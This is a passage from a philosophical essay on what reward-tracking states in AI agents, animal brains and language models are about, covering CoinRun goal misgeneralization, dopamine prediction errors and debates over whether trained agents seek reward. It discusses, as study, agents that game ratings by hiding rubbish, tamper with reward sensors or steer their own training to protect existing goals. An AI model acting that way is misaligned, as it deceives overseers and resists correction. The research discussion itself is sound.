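In CoinRun, both interpretations call for the same repair, which is to train the agent on levels where the coin is away from the wall. This training would improve coin detection in a critic that misrepresents coins, and it would teach a critic that correctly represents walls to represent something else.

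One might drop the notion of content altogether, since little of the engineering depends on it. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) consider this option for a program that recognizes stop signs. On this "No-Content-Just-Evidence" view, the program's output is good evidence of a stop sign but doesn't mean "stop sign". They are sceptical because calling the program a reliable detector of stop signs assumes that we know what it detects, and it may be detecting some very complicated property of the photographs instead. This objection doesn't seem decisive, since one can measure how reliably a high estimate correlates with coins, and how reliably with walls, without knowing how the network produces it. But the reliability depends on the levels used to measure it, so the evidential view doesn't settle whether the critic is mistaken at the empty wall or is merely outside the levels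 where its estimates were good evidence.

### What the training selected

The claim that the critic misrepresents the coin assumes that training singled out the coin. In every successful training run, however, the agent touched a coin, the program issued a reward of 10, and the learning algorithm received that number. Each of these events helps explain the reinforcement. Buckner's *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* (2022) raises a similar problem for Dretske's 1988 theory. Reinforcement learning responds only to how strongly things correlate with reward, and a bird's state may correlate with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark specks at the same time. The problem is greater in CoinRun because the correlations were perfect.

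Two hypothetical faults show how the candidates differ. If the program stopped issuing reward for coins, a high estimate beside a coin would be correct if it were about coins and wrong if it were about reward. If the program issued reward for the coin but a memory error delivered a zero to the algorithm, an estimate about the reward issued would be correct and one about the number received would be wrong. Nothing like this happened in training, so the training history does not favour any candidate.

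Another approach is to ask which event made the difference to learning. The algorithm uses only the number it receives, so the agent would have learned nothing from a coin that gave no reward, and as much from a wall that gave a reward of 10 as from a coin. This suggests that the estimate is about the number. But since natural selection preserves only what leads to reproduction, the same reasoning would make the frog's signal about offspring, which none of the theories implies.

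Cappelen and Dever give a reason why the goal of training might explain a state's content without being its content. They imagine a bank that trains a program to predict which borrowers will default. At first the programmer tells the program only whether each prediction was right, but later scores each mistake by how much it cost the bank. The program might then predict defaults less accurately while losing the bank less money. Cappelen and Dever suggest that it has changed from a detector of defaults into a detector of costly defaults, in which case it isn't making more mistakes.

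Finally, the programmer scores decisions only by the overall financial health of the bank. Cappelen and Dever use a comparison with a human adviser to question whether the program now detects loans that improve the bank's health. If an adviser with the same task claimed to look for such loans, we would think the adviser was holding something back. The adviser must be looking for some other property of the applications, and looking for it because it serves the bank.

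Applied to CoinRun, this argument suggests that the critic detects walls and that reward explains why it does. But the adviser also makes recommendations, which can turn out badly even if the adviser was right about the property. The critic's network may also contain both a state that detects the wall and an output that forecasts reward. At the empty wall, the detection would be correct and the forecast wrong. Assessing the two separately seems more plausible than giving a single verdict on the whole critic. It also removes part of the disagreement, since Neander's theory suits the detector and Millikan's or Shea's suits the forecast. It doesn't settle whether the forecast is about coins, reward or the number.

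### Designers' intentions

CoinRun's designers reward agents to get them to collect coins, and that intention could break the tie. Designers' intentions can't determine the content of every state, but they might still determine it when the training history fits several candidates equally well.

Cappelen and Dever treat intentions as one possible source of function when they adapt teleosemantics to AI. They discuss an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that rates a loan applicant called Lucie as high risk. They ask what makes the program describe Lucie as high risk, when it might merely have mentioned her and a property. Their proposal is that some state of the program has the function of leading to judgements that guide action. They list three places where such a function could come from:

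- the designers' intentions;
- whatever promotes the program's own survival, or the nearest thing it has to survival;
- the goals of the people and the program taken together as one system.

They do not choose between these three sources, which give different results for the CoinRun agent. The intentions behind the game favour the coin. Survival favours reward, because training kept the weight changes that earned more of it. The third source is harder to apply, because Langosco and colleagues trained their agent to study goal misgeneralization, and it served that purpose very well by running past the coin. Even the appeal to intentions is ambiguous, because the people who wrote the game and the people who trained this agent wanted different things from it.

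Cappelen and Dever's rule is to interpret a system in whatever way gives its interpreters the most knowledge. In the test levels, reading a high estimate as "end of the level" produces more true beliefs than reading it as "coin nearby", so under this rule the estimate is presumably about the wall. But the rule makes content depend on what people want to know. In one of their examples, a program assesses the American economy and gradually comes to rely on data from California. Whether its users prefer broad or precise knowledge may then determine whether its verdict of "doing great" is about the United States or California. The rule cannot establish what an agent is aimed at when nobody is interpreting it, though it may be a sensible policy for reading a program's output.

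### Copied and frozen weights

Researchers usually test an agent with its weights frozen, so nothing it experiences can change them, and they may run the test on a copy. If functions come from history, neither freezing nor copying should remove them. A heart keeps its function after natural selection has stopped acting on its owner, and a copied agent has its weights because training produced them in the original. The copy is therefore unlike Swampman, who resembles Davidson by accident.

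Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, reach similar conclusions about language models. They accept that an accidental duplicate of a trained model would lack content, though even brief training would begin to give its states functions. They also discuss systems that add image processing to a language model whose weights stay frozen. If the language model's states were already about things in the world, they still are in the new system.

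Training history is harder to apply when a copy of a critic is put to a new use. Suppose an engineer copies the CoinRun critic into a program that maps levels by finding their end walls. The history of the weights still supports reading the critic's estimates as being about coins or reward, but the engineer chose the critic because it responds to walls. On Shea's theory, design or feedback could give the copy a new function. A high estimate at a wall with no coin would then be an error in the original but a success in the copy.

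### Content that depends on future correction

In Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on how learning would change it, rather than on its past. The content is whatever property error-correcting learning would very probably make the state better at indicating, in its present environment, if learning changed it at all. Buckner gives the example of his three-year-old daughter, who saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a "big kitty". She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, but her concept was already about cats because she was going to learn to exclude tigers from it. She was therefore mistaken by the standard that her own learning was approaching.

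The theory needs a way for a creature to discover errors without being told the right answer. Buckner uses Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. In the model, a neural network uses sensory input to predict the next input, then adjusts its connections to reduce the difference between the prediction and what arrives. A creature that takes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and when these don't appear, it has evidence that something was wrong. The network has too few internal units to memorize every pattern, which pushes it to merge patterns that predict the same things and separate those that predict different things. Over time it tends to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, such as those of cats.

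Buckner argues that the theory can settle disputes about animals. Ravens that hide food behave differently when another raven is watching, but researchers long disagreed about whether ravens represent seeing or only the direction of another bird's gaze. In an experiment by Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner, ravens first learned to use a peephole to find and steal food that a person was hiding. Later they hid food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. They guarded the food as they did when another bird could see them, though there was no gaze to follow. On Buckner's view, a state about seeing, unlike one about gaze, should be able to incorporate new signs of seeing in this way, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

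Applying Buckner's theory to the CoinRun critic stretches its intended scope. Buckner applies it to whole animals, not their parts, excludes learning in which an outside source supplies the correct answer, and assigns the simplest reinforcement learning to a lower kind of content. The critic does calculate its own prediction errors, but from a reward that the game supplies.

In the original levels, nothing would ever push the critic to separate the coin from the wall. Buckner quotes William James, who doubted that we would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. In levels with displaced coins, learning would separate them, though not all of its corrections would be equally strong. Suppose the estimate at the empty wall is 9, the discount is 0.999, and the agent stays where it is. The prediction error at each step is

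0 + 0.999 × 9 − 9 = −0.009

which is hardly noticeable. If the run ends there without reward, the error is 0 + 0 − 9 = −9. If the agent bumps into a coin where the estimate is only 6, the error is 10 + 0 − 6 = 4. Errors of this size would gradually make the estimates follow the coin. By Buckner's standard, an agent that is learning in these levels would already have an estimate about the coin, or about the reward it brings, and the high estimate at the empty wall would be an error.

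Buckner's theory gives a different result for an agent that no longer learns. He holds that if a creature cannot improve even with strong evidence of its errors, its states are not about anything beyond what it can distinguish at its best. A frog that will always snap at pellets therefore has no state of the kind his theory describes that is about flies. Similarly, a frozen critic will keep giving high estimates at empty walls, so its estimate would be about the wall at most.

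An operator could then change what the estimate is about by switching training on or off, without changing any weights. The frozen agent seems closer to the frog, because Buckner's theory depends on the agent's own ability to correct itself. Anybody could restart its training, but the training program belongs to the developers. Continued learning does not guarantee that a state will come to be about the intended goal either. If a fault rewarded the agent at empty walls, its corrections would lead it toward the faulty reward.

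Some agents can correct themselves while their weights are frozen. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that language models can work out a new task from a few examples in a prompt. But evidence of error is not enough for an agent to correct itself. The agent that Shah and colleagues studied kept following a misleading partner even though its inputs included the penalties it received.

### Language models trained in two stages

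Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. In post-training, they adapt the model to give better answers, often with a reward function learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. This method also limits how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour.

The two stages reward different things, so anyone who holds a theory based on history has to decide which stage gave a state its function. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether either stage could produce states about things in the world, such as dogs or uranium, when the model has received only text. For a state to be about a thing, they require that it carry information about the thing and that training selected it for carrying that information. They think language models easily meet the first requirement, because the people who wrote the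 text interacted with the world. Most people know about enriched uranium only from what others have said or written, but their thoughts are still about uranium.

Selection is the harder requirement, because the success of a next-token prediction depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument therefore relies on post-training. They imagine judges who rank answers only by factual accuracy, and a training method that makes the preferred answers more likely. Training then preserves certain internal states because they carry information about the facts, which helps the model give true answers. These states acquire the function of tracking the facts, even if the model still makes mistakes.

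Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pre-training is sometimes enough. People can describe the same situation in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by keeping track of the situation than by memorizing sentences. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a network trained only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. The network developed internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When researchers altered the state for one square, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because ordinary text doesn't follow rules as strict as Othello's.

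Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, rejects the argument from post-training. He finds it odd that a relatively marginal procedure should determine whether a model has content. Pre-training accounts for most of what makes these models impressive, and GPT-3 outperformed earlier models on a range of tasks without the further training those models had received. Grindrod doesn't think pre-training can supply the missing function either. If developers trained a model on a sophisticated artificial language whose words referred to nothing, it would presumably predict that language just as well.

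Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that having content and being impressive are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states that are about things, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any such states. This seems right, and a small amount of training can certainly introduce a new standard of success. In a later blog post, also titled *The Vector Grounding Problem*, they add that post-training has become increasingly central to what models can do, which makes "marginal" less apt.

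Grindrod's objection does point to a gap. Suppose pre-training builds a state that tracks which cities are capitals, and post-training leaves it unchanged. On Garson's broad definition, the state can count as selected because it lasted while other things disappeared. On a stricter definition, it counts as selected only if post-training kept it because it helped the model answer accurately, and its survival alone doesn't show that.

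The imaginary judges also remove the problem that CoinRun raised, because they reward only the truth. In CoinRun's training levels the coin was always at the wall, but in real post-training judges sometimes prefer a convincing falsehood to the truth, and the training then rewards the falsehood. A state that tracks what judges will believe could therefore earn at least as much reward as one that tracks the facts. It doesn't follow that the states are about approval. On Papineau's theory, a vervet's alarm call is about eagles even if other things cause most of the calls, and a state could similarly be about the facts if its match with the facts explains why it was worth keeping. Showing this would require evidence of why particular states earned reward, and the judges' instructions to prefer accurate answers don't provide it.

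Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that two identical models could differ in content. In their example, one model goes through pre-training and post-training, while another goes through only pre-training and, by extraordinary luck, ends up with exactly the same weights. States that got their content from post-training in the first model would have no content in the second, even though the two models would give the same answers and respond identically to any experiment on their internal states. This resembles the CoinRun disagreement, except that here a single theory assigns different content to identical networks.

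Grindrod prefers to set internal states aside and apply theories of linguistic meaning to what the models write. He holds that a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language people already use, whether or not anything inside the model has content. This may explain why the word "Paris" in a model's answer refers to Paris, but it doesn't explain what a reward-tracking state represents, because that state isn't a word in a public language. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière that the relevant question is how representations connect to things in the world, but argues that they have not answered it.

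The candidates for what such a state is about may also be poorly chosen. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models may track features that matter for prediction or reward without dividing up the world as people do. In the maze experiments, many agents detected what the researchers called "yellow" through a single colour channel. "Truth" and "approval" may be equally rough descriptions of what a language model's states track. If so, the model's training history could favour a content that people have no word for.

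## Whether predicted reward and prediction errors describe or direct

The best-studied reward-tracking states are in the brains of animals. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague published recordings from dopamine neurons, which are cells in the midbrain that release the chemical dopamine. The recordings came from awake monkeys that had learned to expect a squirt of fruit juice about a second after a cue, typically a sound or a flash of light. Dopamine neurons fire at a background rate, which changed as follows:

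- If juice arrived without the cue, there was a burst of firing just after the juice.
- If the cue came first and juice followed, the burst came after the cue, and the juice produced no response.
- If the cue came but the experimenters withheld the juice, there was a burst after the cue and then a dip below the background rate when the juice was due.

The dopamine firing fits the reward prediction error much better than it fits pleasure. If dopamine simply signalled pleasure, expected juice would have produced a burst and the cue would not. Suppose a squirt of juice counts as a reward of 1, and ignore discounting. Unexpected juice gives an error of 1 − 0 = 1. Once the monkey has learned what the cue means, the cue raises the expected reward from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 comes at the cue, and the juice gives 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice never comes, the error is 0 − 1 = −1.

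These signals can cause learning as well as accompany it. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews studies in which researchers made dopamine neurons fire by using an electric current, or light on genetically modified cells. Monkeys and rodents repeat actions that lead to this stimulation. Their dopamine neurons also begin to respond to cues that precede it, and if the stimulation then doesn't come, firing dips just as it does when expected juice doesn't arrive.

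### What a prediction error is about

Shea argues in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2014) that the dopamine signal both describes and directs, and that it is about another representation. One can set out the argument in six steps:

1. The brain has an estimate of how much reward an action brings on average, and uses it to choose actions.
2. The dopamine signal varies with the difference between this estimate and the reward that has just arrived.
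3. The brain uses the signal to revise the estimate up or down, in proportion to the difference.
4. The signal therefore has the descriptive content that the estimate differs from the present reward by a certain amount, and the directive content that the brain is to revise the estimate accordingly.
5. A state is a metarepresentation if the content of another representation is part of what makes it correct or satisfied.
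6. The dopamine signal is therefore a metarepresentation.

The fourth step needs a theory of content, and a consumer theory such as Papineau's would support it. Revising the estimate by a given amount tends to improve later choices only if the estimate differed from the reward by about that amount, so on such a theory, that is the condition the signal represents.

The fifth step excludes states that are about another representation but not about its content. For example, a shopper's remark that a price tag came from a dot-matrix printer is about the tag but not its content, while a remark that the price is lower than last week's is about the content. An animal's state can meet this condition even if the animal lacks the concept of a representation.

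Suppose a monkey presses a lever and its brain closes half the gap between the estimate and the reward each time:

| Drops expected | Drops received | Prediction error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| 8 | 5 | −3 | 6.5 |
| 8 | 10 | +2 | 9 |

Five drops of juice can produce a positive or a negative error, depending on the estimate, and an error of +2 can follow either five drops or ten. The error therefore measures exactly how far the juice departed from the estimate, but it is a poor guide to the amount of juice. When the cleaning robot drove into the kitchen, it received no reward, and its error of 2.4 came from the difference between two of its own estimates.

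A large error doesn't always mean the estimate was wrong. If a lever gives ten drops half the time and nothing otherwise, five is the correct estimate of the average, but every press produces an error of +5 or −5. Shea's account allows for this, because the error's descriptive content is only that the estimate differs from the present reward.

The signal's two kinds of content can also fail separately. If an experimenter stimulates the neurons when a monkey has received exactly what it expected, the descriptive content is false, and the brain raises an estimate that was already correct. If an injury stops dopamine from affecting the cells that store the estimate, the descriptive content may be true while the directive content is not satisfied. Shea defends talk of representation partly on the grounds that misrepresentation explains failure. For example, an animal that keeps pressing a lever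 only for stimulation is learning from errors its estimates did not contain.

On a more modest interpretation, the prediction error signal might mean only that the present reward is larger or smaller than past ones, without referring to any other representation. This is plausible because an estimate learned from experience is roughly an average of past rewards. The stimulation experiments count against it. When a cue has been followed by stimulation instead of extra juice, the signal still dips if the stimulation doesn't come, so the brain seems to compare what happens with its own prediction, however it acquired that prediction. The modest interpretation could count the stimulation as a past reward, but then "reward" would no longer mean something outside the brain that benefits the animal.

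Figdor, in *Shannon + Friston = Content*, agrees that mental states can be about things but denies that prediction errors represent anything. Figdor calls them evaluations, which are constrained by the outside world and used by the system to adjust itself. The argument starts from Skyrms's view that a signal's content consists of the changes it makes to probabilities. Peter Godfrey-Smith objected that changes in probabilities are no use to an organism, because it needs to know how the world probably is. Likewise, a monkey cannot work out from an error of +2 how many drops to expect. But a part of the brain that already holds an estimate of three needs only the difference, and sending that is more efficient than sending the whole estimate again.

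Figdor and Shea may disagree less than they seem to. Figdor accepts that evaluations have purposes and standards of their own. A signal of +2 when the reward was exactly as expected would presumably fall short of any such standard, and Shea's condition requires only that a signal can be correct or satisfied. Their remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call a state a "representation" if its only function is to change another state.

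Another objection is that Shea has the order backwards. A representation has to exist before a prediction error can be about it, but the estimate becomes accurate through learning from prediction errors. Defenders reply that becoming accurate is different from acquiring content. An estimate could be about reward from the start, perhaps through an inherited structure, and be badly wrong until prediction errors correct it. This reply seems right, but it means that an account of prediction errors cannot explain what the estimate is about.

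### Juice, sweetness, calories or fitness

The reward a monkey's brain predicts could be the juice, its sweetness, its calories, or the contribution those calories make to survival and reproduction. In ordinary life these occur together, as the coin and the wall did in CoinRun.

De Araujo and colleagues (2008), in *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling*, separated sweetness from calories by using mice that lacked a protein needed to detect sweet tastes. With experience, these mice came to prefer sugar water to plain water, but they didn't develop a preference for sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. Drinking sugar water also released dopamine in their ventral striatum, a region that receives signals from dopamine neurons. Neither the preference for sugar water nor the dopamine release therefore required the mice to taste sweetness.

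In normal mice, sucralose also releases dopamine, so calories are not necessary either. On an informational theory, a normal mouse's state may be about sweetness or calories, whichever occurs, in which case its response to sucralose is not a mistake. Responding to sweetness was useful to the mouse's ancestors because sweet food supplied energy, so on Millikan's or Papineau's theory the state would be about energy, and sucralose would make it misrepresent. The same disagreement arises about the frog, but the mouse has two routes to the same signal, and one of them can correct the other.

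The case for fitness is weaker. Schultz links the pursuit of reward to survival and evolutionary selection, but adds that animals need not be aware of these consequences. None of the theories of content implies that the frog's signal is about offspring, and there is no better reason to think a mouse's estimate is. But Schultz does use fitness to decide what counts as a reward. He excludes addictive drugs because they take over the brain's reward mechanisms without reliably benefiting the animal. This exclusion requires some standard for reward beyond whether something makes dopamine neurons fire.

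The estimate seems to be about the juice's subjective value, meaning what it is worth to the animal, rather than its quantity. Schultz describes an experiment in which monkeys chose between a certain amount of juice and a gamble with two equally likely amounts. When they chose each option equally often, the certain amount was larger than the gamble's average, but dopamine neurons responded similarly to both. In another experiment, monkeys received 0.15 millilitres more than a gamble's average. The neurons responded more strongly when the amounts fell in the range where extra juice most affected the monkeys' choices. Schultz concludes that the neurons signal errors in subjective value.

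This doesn't settle what the estimate is about, because researchers infer subjective value from the animal's choices. If the estimate were only about subjective value, it could be wrong about how much value was coming, but the animal could hardly be wrong to value sucralose. The measurements establish the scale on which the brain compares rewards, without showing whether it values the right things by some further standard, such as nutrition.

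Dopamine neurons also respond to features of a reward that don't affect its value. Sharpe and Schoenbaum (2018) pointed out that in every study linking dopamine to errors in predicting value, the neurons might have been responding to errors in predicting specific features of the reward. Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues (2019), in *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors*, tested this by changing the flavour of a drink while keeping its value the same. Rats learned from a smell whether to go to a well on the left or the right, where they received one or three drops of grape or tropical punch Kool-Aid. They responded faster when they expected three drops, but flavour didn't affect their speed, and they drank equal amounts of both flavours in a separate test.

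The researchers recorded from 30 cells they identified as probable dopamine neurons. As expected, firing rose when the rats received extra drops and fell when drops were missing. But firing also rose when only the flavour changed, from grape to punch or the reverse. Each neuron responded about equally to both changes, so a single neuron's activity showed that something unexpected had happened but not what. The pattern across the neurons did reveal the flavour, but only in the early trials after a change and only for the drops that had changed. Once the rats were used to the new flavour, the pattern no longer distinguished grape from punch, so it carried information about errors in predicting flavour and not just about flavour.

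Stalnaker and colleagues found something similar in people, who learned to associate pictures with sweet and savoury food smells they liked equally. When the smell unexpectedly switched, the researchers could use midbrain activity to identify the new kind of smell with about 63% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. On later trials, their accuracy was no better than guessing.

If the brain uses this information, Shea's account needs to be broader. The signal would describe both which feature of the reward the brain had predicted wrongly and how much the reward differed from the prediction. Stalnaker and colleagues did not show that other brain areas use the pattern, and their experiments could not separate the effect of the old flavour's absence from that of the new one's arrival. But they cite an experiment in which artificial dopamine stimulation made animals learn about a cue they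 would otherwise have ignored. When the experimenters later made the reward less attractive, the animals responded less to the cue, so the stimulation had helped them learn which reward the cue predicted, not just that the cue was good.

Another possible explanation is that the brain turns success at any task into a reward. *Dissociable Reward and Timing Signals in Human Midbrain and Ventral Striatum* notes that prediction errors in the human ventral striatum tend to track whatever a task requires people to learn, such as the probability of a reward, a sensory event or another person's character. If correct predictions are themselves rewarding, all of these could be reward prediction errors after all. That would preserve the theory, but "reward" would then cover almost anything an animal has a reason to learn about.

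### Desires and goals

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) explains desire in terms of the same learning signals. On his theory, to desire something is to constitute it as a reward, which means that perceiving or thinking that it has happened tends to contribute to a positive learning signal. Schroeder regards people's efforts to get what they desire, and their pleasure when they get it, as typical effects of desire.

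For example, suppose a father wants his daughter to pass an exam. News that she passed helps produce a learning signal, which strengthens whatever he did or thought that led up to it. The reward is her passing, and the signal only makes it a reward for him. If someone falsely tells him that she passed, the signal occurs but his desire remains unsatisfied. Schroeder's theory therefore connects desire to a brain signal without implying that people desire the signal.

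Schroeder's theory has to distinguish rewards from things that predict them. A flash of light that predicts juice also produces a dopamine burst in a monkey, but it would be odd to conclude that the monkey wants the light for its own sake. Schroeder's supporters could reply that the burst depends on a learned connection and would disappear if juice stopped following the light. This reply works for the light, but many human desires also seem to begin as learned connections. A person who first earns money to buy food may later want money for its own sake, and it is hard to tell from the learning signal alone when this changed.

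In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan argues that Schroeder's kind of theory makes it more plausible that machines could have desires, because it doesn't require particular feelings or behaviour. The theory still requires the machine to represent what it desires. In CoinRun, the program issued a reward when the agent touched a coin, whether or not the agent detected the coin. It would be hard to argue on this theory that the agent desired coins, since its critic hardly responded to them.

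Butlin reaches a different result by asking when a history of learning gives a whole system a goal. He begins with functions, which he thinks both natural selection and learning from feedback can create. Something doesn't have a function just because its effects help it persist. A leaking gas hose may stay unmended because the fumes poison whoever comes to fix it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows Shea in holding that selection and learning differ from such cases because they can build up complex systems that reliably produce certain outcomes.

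Functions of this kind belong to a system's parts. Butlin argues that reinforcement learning also gives the whole system a goal, greater reward, because this kind of learning takes account of how each action affects what comes next. We can then explain an action that brings no immediate reward by the reward it makes available later. An image classifier has no such goal, since its answer to one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next.

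On Butlin's account, systems that behave identically can differ in their goals. A network could be trained by supervised learning to copy every move of an agent that plays Atari games. The agent has the goal of greater reward, but on this account the copy does not, because its training took no account of how one move affects the next. An agent whose weights are frozen keeps its goal, since its actions still result from the right kind of learning.

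Butlin's account implies that the CoinRun agent has the goal of greater reward, even though it runs straight past coins. For Butlin, a goal is a standard by which an agent's actions succeed or fail, and it need not predict behaviour. The agent fails by this standard when it misses the coin, and an agent that jammed its own reward sensor at a high reading would succeed. The agent's goal may therefore differ from both what its designers intended and what it actually pursues.

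In some agents, predicted reward also directly guides the choice of actions. *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) describes an algorithm called R-Max, which keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward expected in each situation. It looks several steps ahead, adds up the rewards and takes the first action of the sequence with the highest total. Butlin argues that agents which search ahead like this can act for reasons. The estimates in R-Max's tables are descriptive, but they affect behaviour as beliefs about reward would in a creature that wanted reward. The CoinRun critic's estimates could not direct the actor in this way.

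### Whether trained agents seek reward

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes an agent's behaviour but usually doesn't become what the agent seeks. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that would reliably rather get reward without completing its task than complete the task without getting reward. The CoinRun agent is not a reward optimizer by this definition, because it passed up rewards it could easily have collected.

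Turner's main argument is that reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. When someone eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers learning that strengthens thoughts like "the shop is nearby" or "it will be fun to see my friends". Few of these thoughts are about reward. Similarly, a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more likely to recognize rubbish and pick it up. If it later discovers that a button produces the reward, it has no particular reason to press it, because its training never strengthened thoughts about getting reward.

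Turner argues that selecting agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets a reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training favours seeking the goal, seeking red things and seeking reward equally. Similarly, evolution selected humans for reproductive success, but most people's desires are about other things.

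Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that the agent explores thoroughly. A person who has never tried cocaine isn't compelled to cross the world for it, however rewarding it would be. Turner adds that a sufficiently intelligent agent might deliberately avoid the reward button. If it cares about tidying, it can foresee that pressing the button would change what it cares about, and that less rubbish would then end up in the bin.

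In a comment on the essay, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that if a system understands the world well, choosing whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outperform a policy of completing the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking policy over time. Lukas Finnveden added that the reward nearly always differs slightly from any other sensible aim. For instance, an AI that learns from people's ratings can usually do slightly better by working out what the person will rate highly.

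Suppose a robot that really tidies earns an average reward of 0.95, while a robot that aims at its supervisor's ratings earns 0.97 because it sometimes hides rubbish where the supervisor won't look. Christiano's and Finnveden's argument depends on whether training is sensitive to that difference of 0.02. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change what the agent pursued. But if training stops within 0.02 of the best possible score, as the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues allows, it could still produce the robot that really tidies. In the same discussion, Steve Byrnes, who studies how brains learn, made the related point that other features of training, such as penalties that favour simpler networks, can outweigh a slight advantage in reward.

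Byrnes preferred the weaker claim that agents won't necessarily seek reward. Early in training, an agent might come to want reward, completion of the task, or both. If it is intelligent enough by then, it may steer its later learning to protect what it already wants. Turner's arguments seem to establish only the weaker claim, since they show that training won't inevitably produce a reward optimizer, but not that it is unlikely to.

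In 2023, Turner restricted the essay's scope to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment, so it doesn't cover agents like R-Max. Language models raise a further difficulty because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that it could strengthen. Turner has since accepted this point but still predicts that ordinary training won't turn a model into a reward optimizer.

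De Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests in *Evidentialism about Reward* that much of the difficulty comes from expecting reward to be both a simple signal that updates value estimates and what the agent ultimately tries to achieve. If food and sex play both roles in humans, then science and love are only means to them. If people's acquired goals play both roles, it is unclear how people could have learned those goals, since learning already requires something to aim at.

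De Font-Reaulx's solution is to treat reward signals as evidence. Light on the retina helps a person estimate how far away an object is, but the estimate is about the distance and not the light. Similarly, reward signals help the mind estimate a hidden quantity he calls basic value. Pressing a button to produce reward signals would then be like creating an optical illusion for oneself, and an agent that understood this would have no reason to do it.

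Ordinary temporal difference learning can still work on this view if the signals are right on average. Suppose a snack has a basic value of 2. If its signals vary between 1 and 3 and average 2, the estimate will settle near 2. If they average 5 because the snack is sugary, the estimate will settle near 5, and more experience won't correct it. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of an agent whose basic value is healthy eating but whose signal is sugar.

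This explains how a value estimate could be about something other than the signal that trained it. But calling the sugar signal misleading assumes that the agent's basic value is healthy eating. De Font-Reaulx defines basic value by its role in the mind, as a quantity that regulates motivation in proportion to its size. If the agent's estimates follow sugar, that role doesn't distinguish healthy eating from sweetness. A theory of content would still have to determine which of the two the estimates are about.

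### Reward numbers as a language for goals

Turner holds that a reward function is best understood as a reinforcement schedule and does not encode a goal. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) treat reward as a language for expressing goals. They borrow the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. "Rex chased the cat" and "the cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. Abel and Ho argue that reward numbers are also syntax, and that the numbers' meaning is a preference over policies.

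A reward of 7 means nothing on its own. If a designer multiplies every reward by ten, the 7 becomes 70, but the ranking of policies stays the same. The same applies to values. This limits what a prediction error can describe. An error of +2 can mean that the reward was two units higher than the estimate, but only on a scale they share. If both were ten times larger, the error would be +20 and the agent would have the same preferences.

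Abel and Ho use reward shaping to show how designers can express the same goal with different numbers. In reward shaping, designers add intermediate rewards to encourage progress. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours and gets one extra point for every minute cut from the previous day's practice time. The runner could slow down by five minutes one day and speed up by five the next, earning five points every two days without getting any faster. If the runner also loses a point for every minute added, the gains and losses cancel out. Adding rewards that balance in this way doesn't change the best way to act.

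Some preferences cannot be expressed by rewards that depend only on the agent's present situation and action. For example, a robot varnishes a kitchen floor and then a bedroom floor. Its owner wants both floors matt or both gloss, but the robot keeps no record of what it did in the kitchen. Each plan's total is the kitchen reward plus the bedroom reward. There are four possible rewards, one for each finish in each room. The two matching plans together use each reward once, and so do the two mixed plans. If each matching plan earns 10, the mixed plans earn 20 between them, so at least one earns 10 or more. No choice of rewards can therefore make both matching plans better than both mixed ones.

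Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem that generalizes this. In any finite environment of the standard kind, there is at least one way to divide policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones for which no such reward function exists. Designers can often avoid the problem by giving the agent more information, such as a record of the kitchen floor, or by using a richer language for goals. Bowling and colleagues later identified exactly which preferences ordinary rewards can express, given certain assumptions about how preferences over policies relate to preferences over outcomes. The preferences must satisfy four standard axioms of rational choice and a fifth about how the agent weighs rewards over time.

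On Abel and Ho's account, the meaning of a reward function is directive, since it ranks ways of acting rather than describing the world. Two reward functions can mean the same thing in some environments and different things in others. In CoinRun's original levels, a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end rank every policy in the same order, so they express the same preference. In levels where the coin has been moved, they express different preferences. The designers can say which levels they had in mind when they wrote the reward function, but for a trained agent's value estimates, the only levels available for comparison are the ones it has seen.

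## Finding reward-tracking states inside language models

For each token, a language model computes a list of several thousand numbers at each of its layers, called its hidden state. Researchers can read every number the model computes while it answers a question, and they can change any of them and run the model again. Nobody has this kind of access to a monkey's brain. But the numbers aren't labeled, so researchers need a standard for when a state represents something before they can call some of the numbers an estimate of reward.

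### When a state counts as a representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on theories such as Shea's to propose three criteria for representation. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to perform its task, and the state could in principle misrepresent the property.

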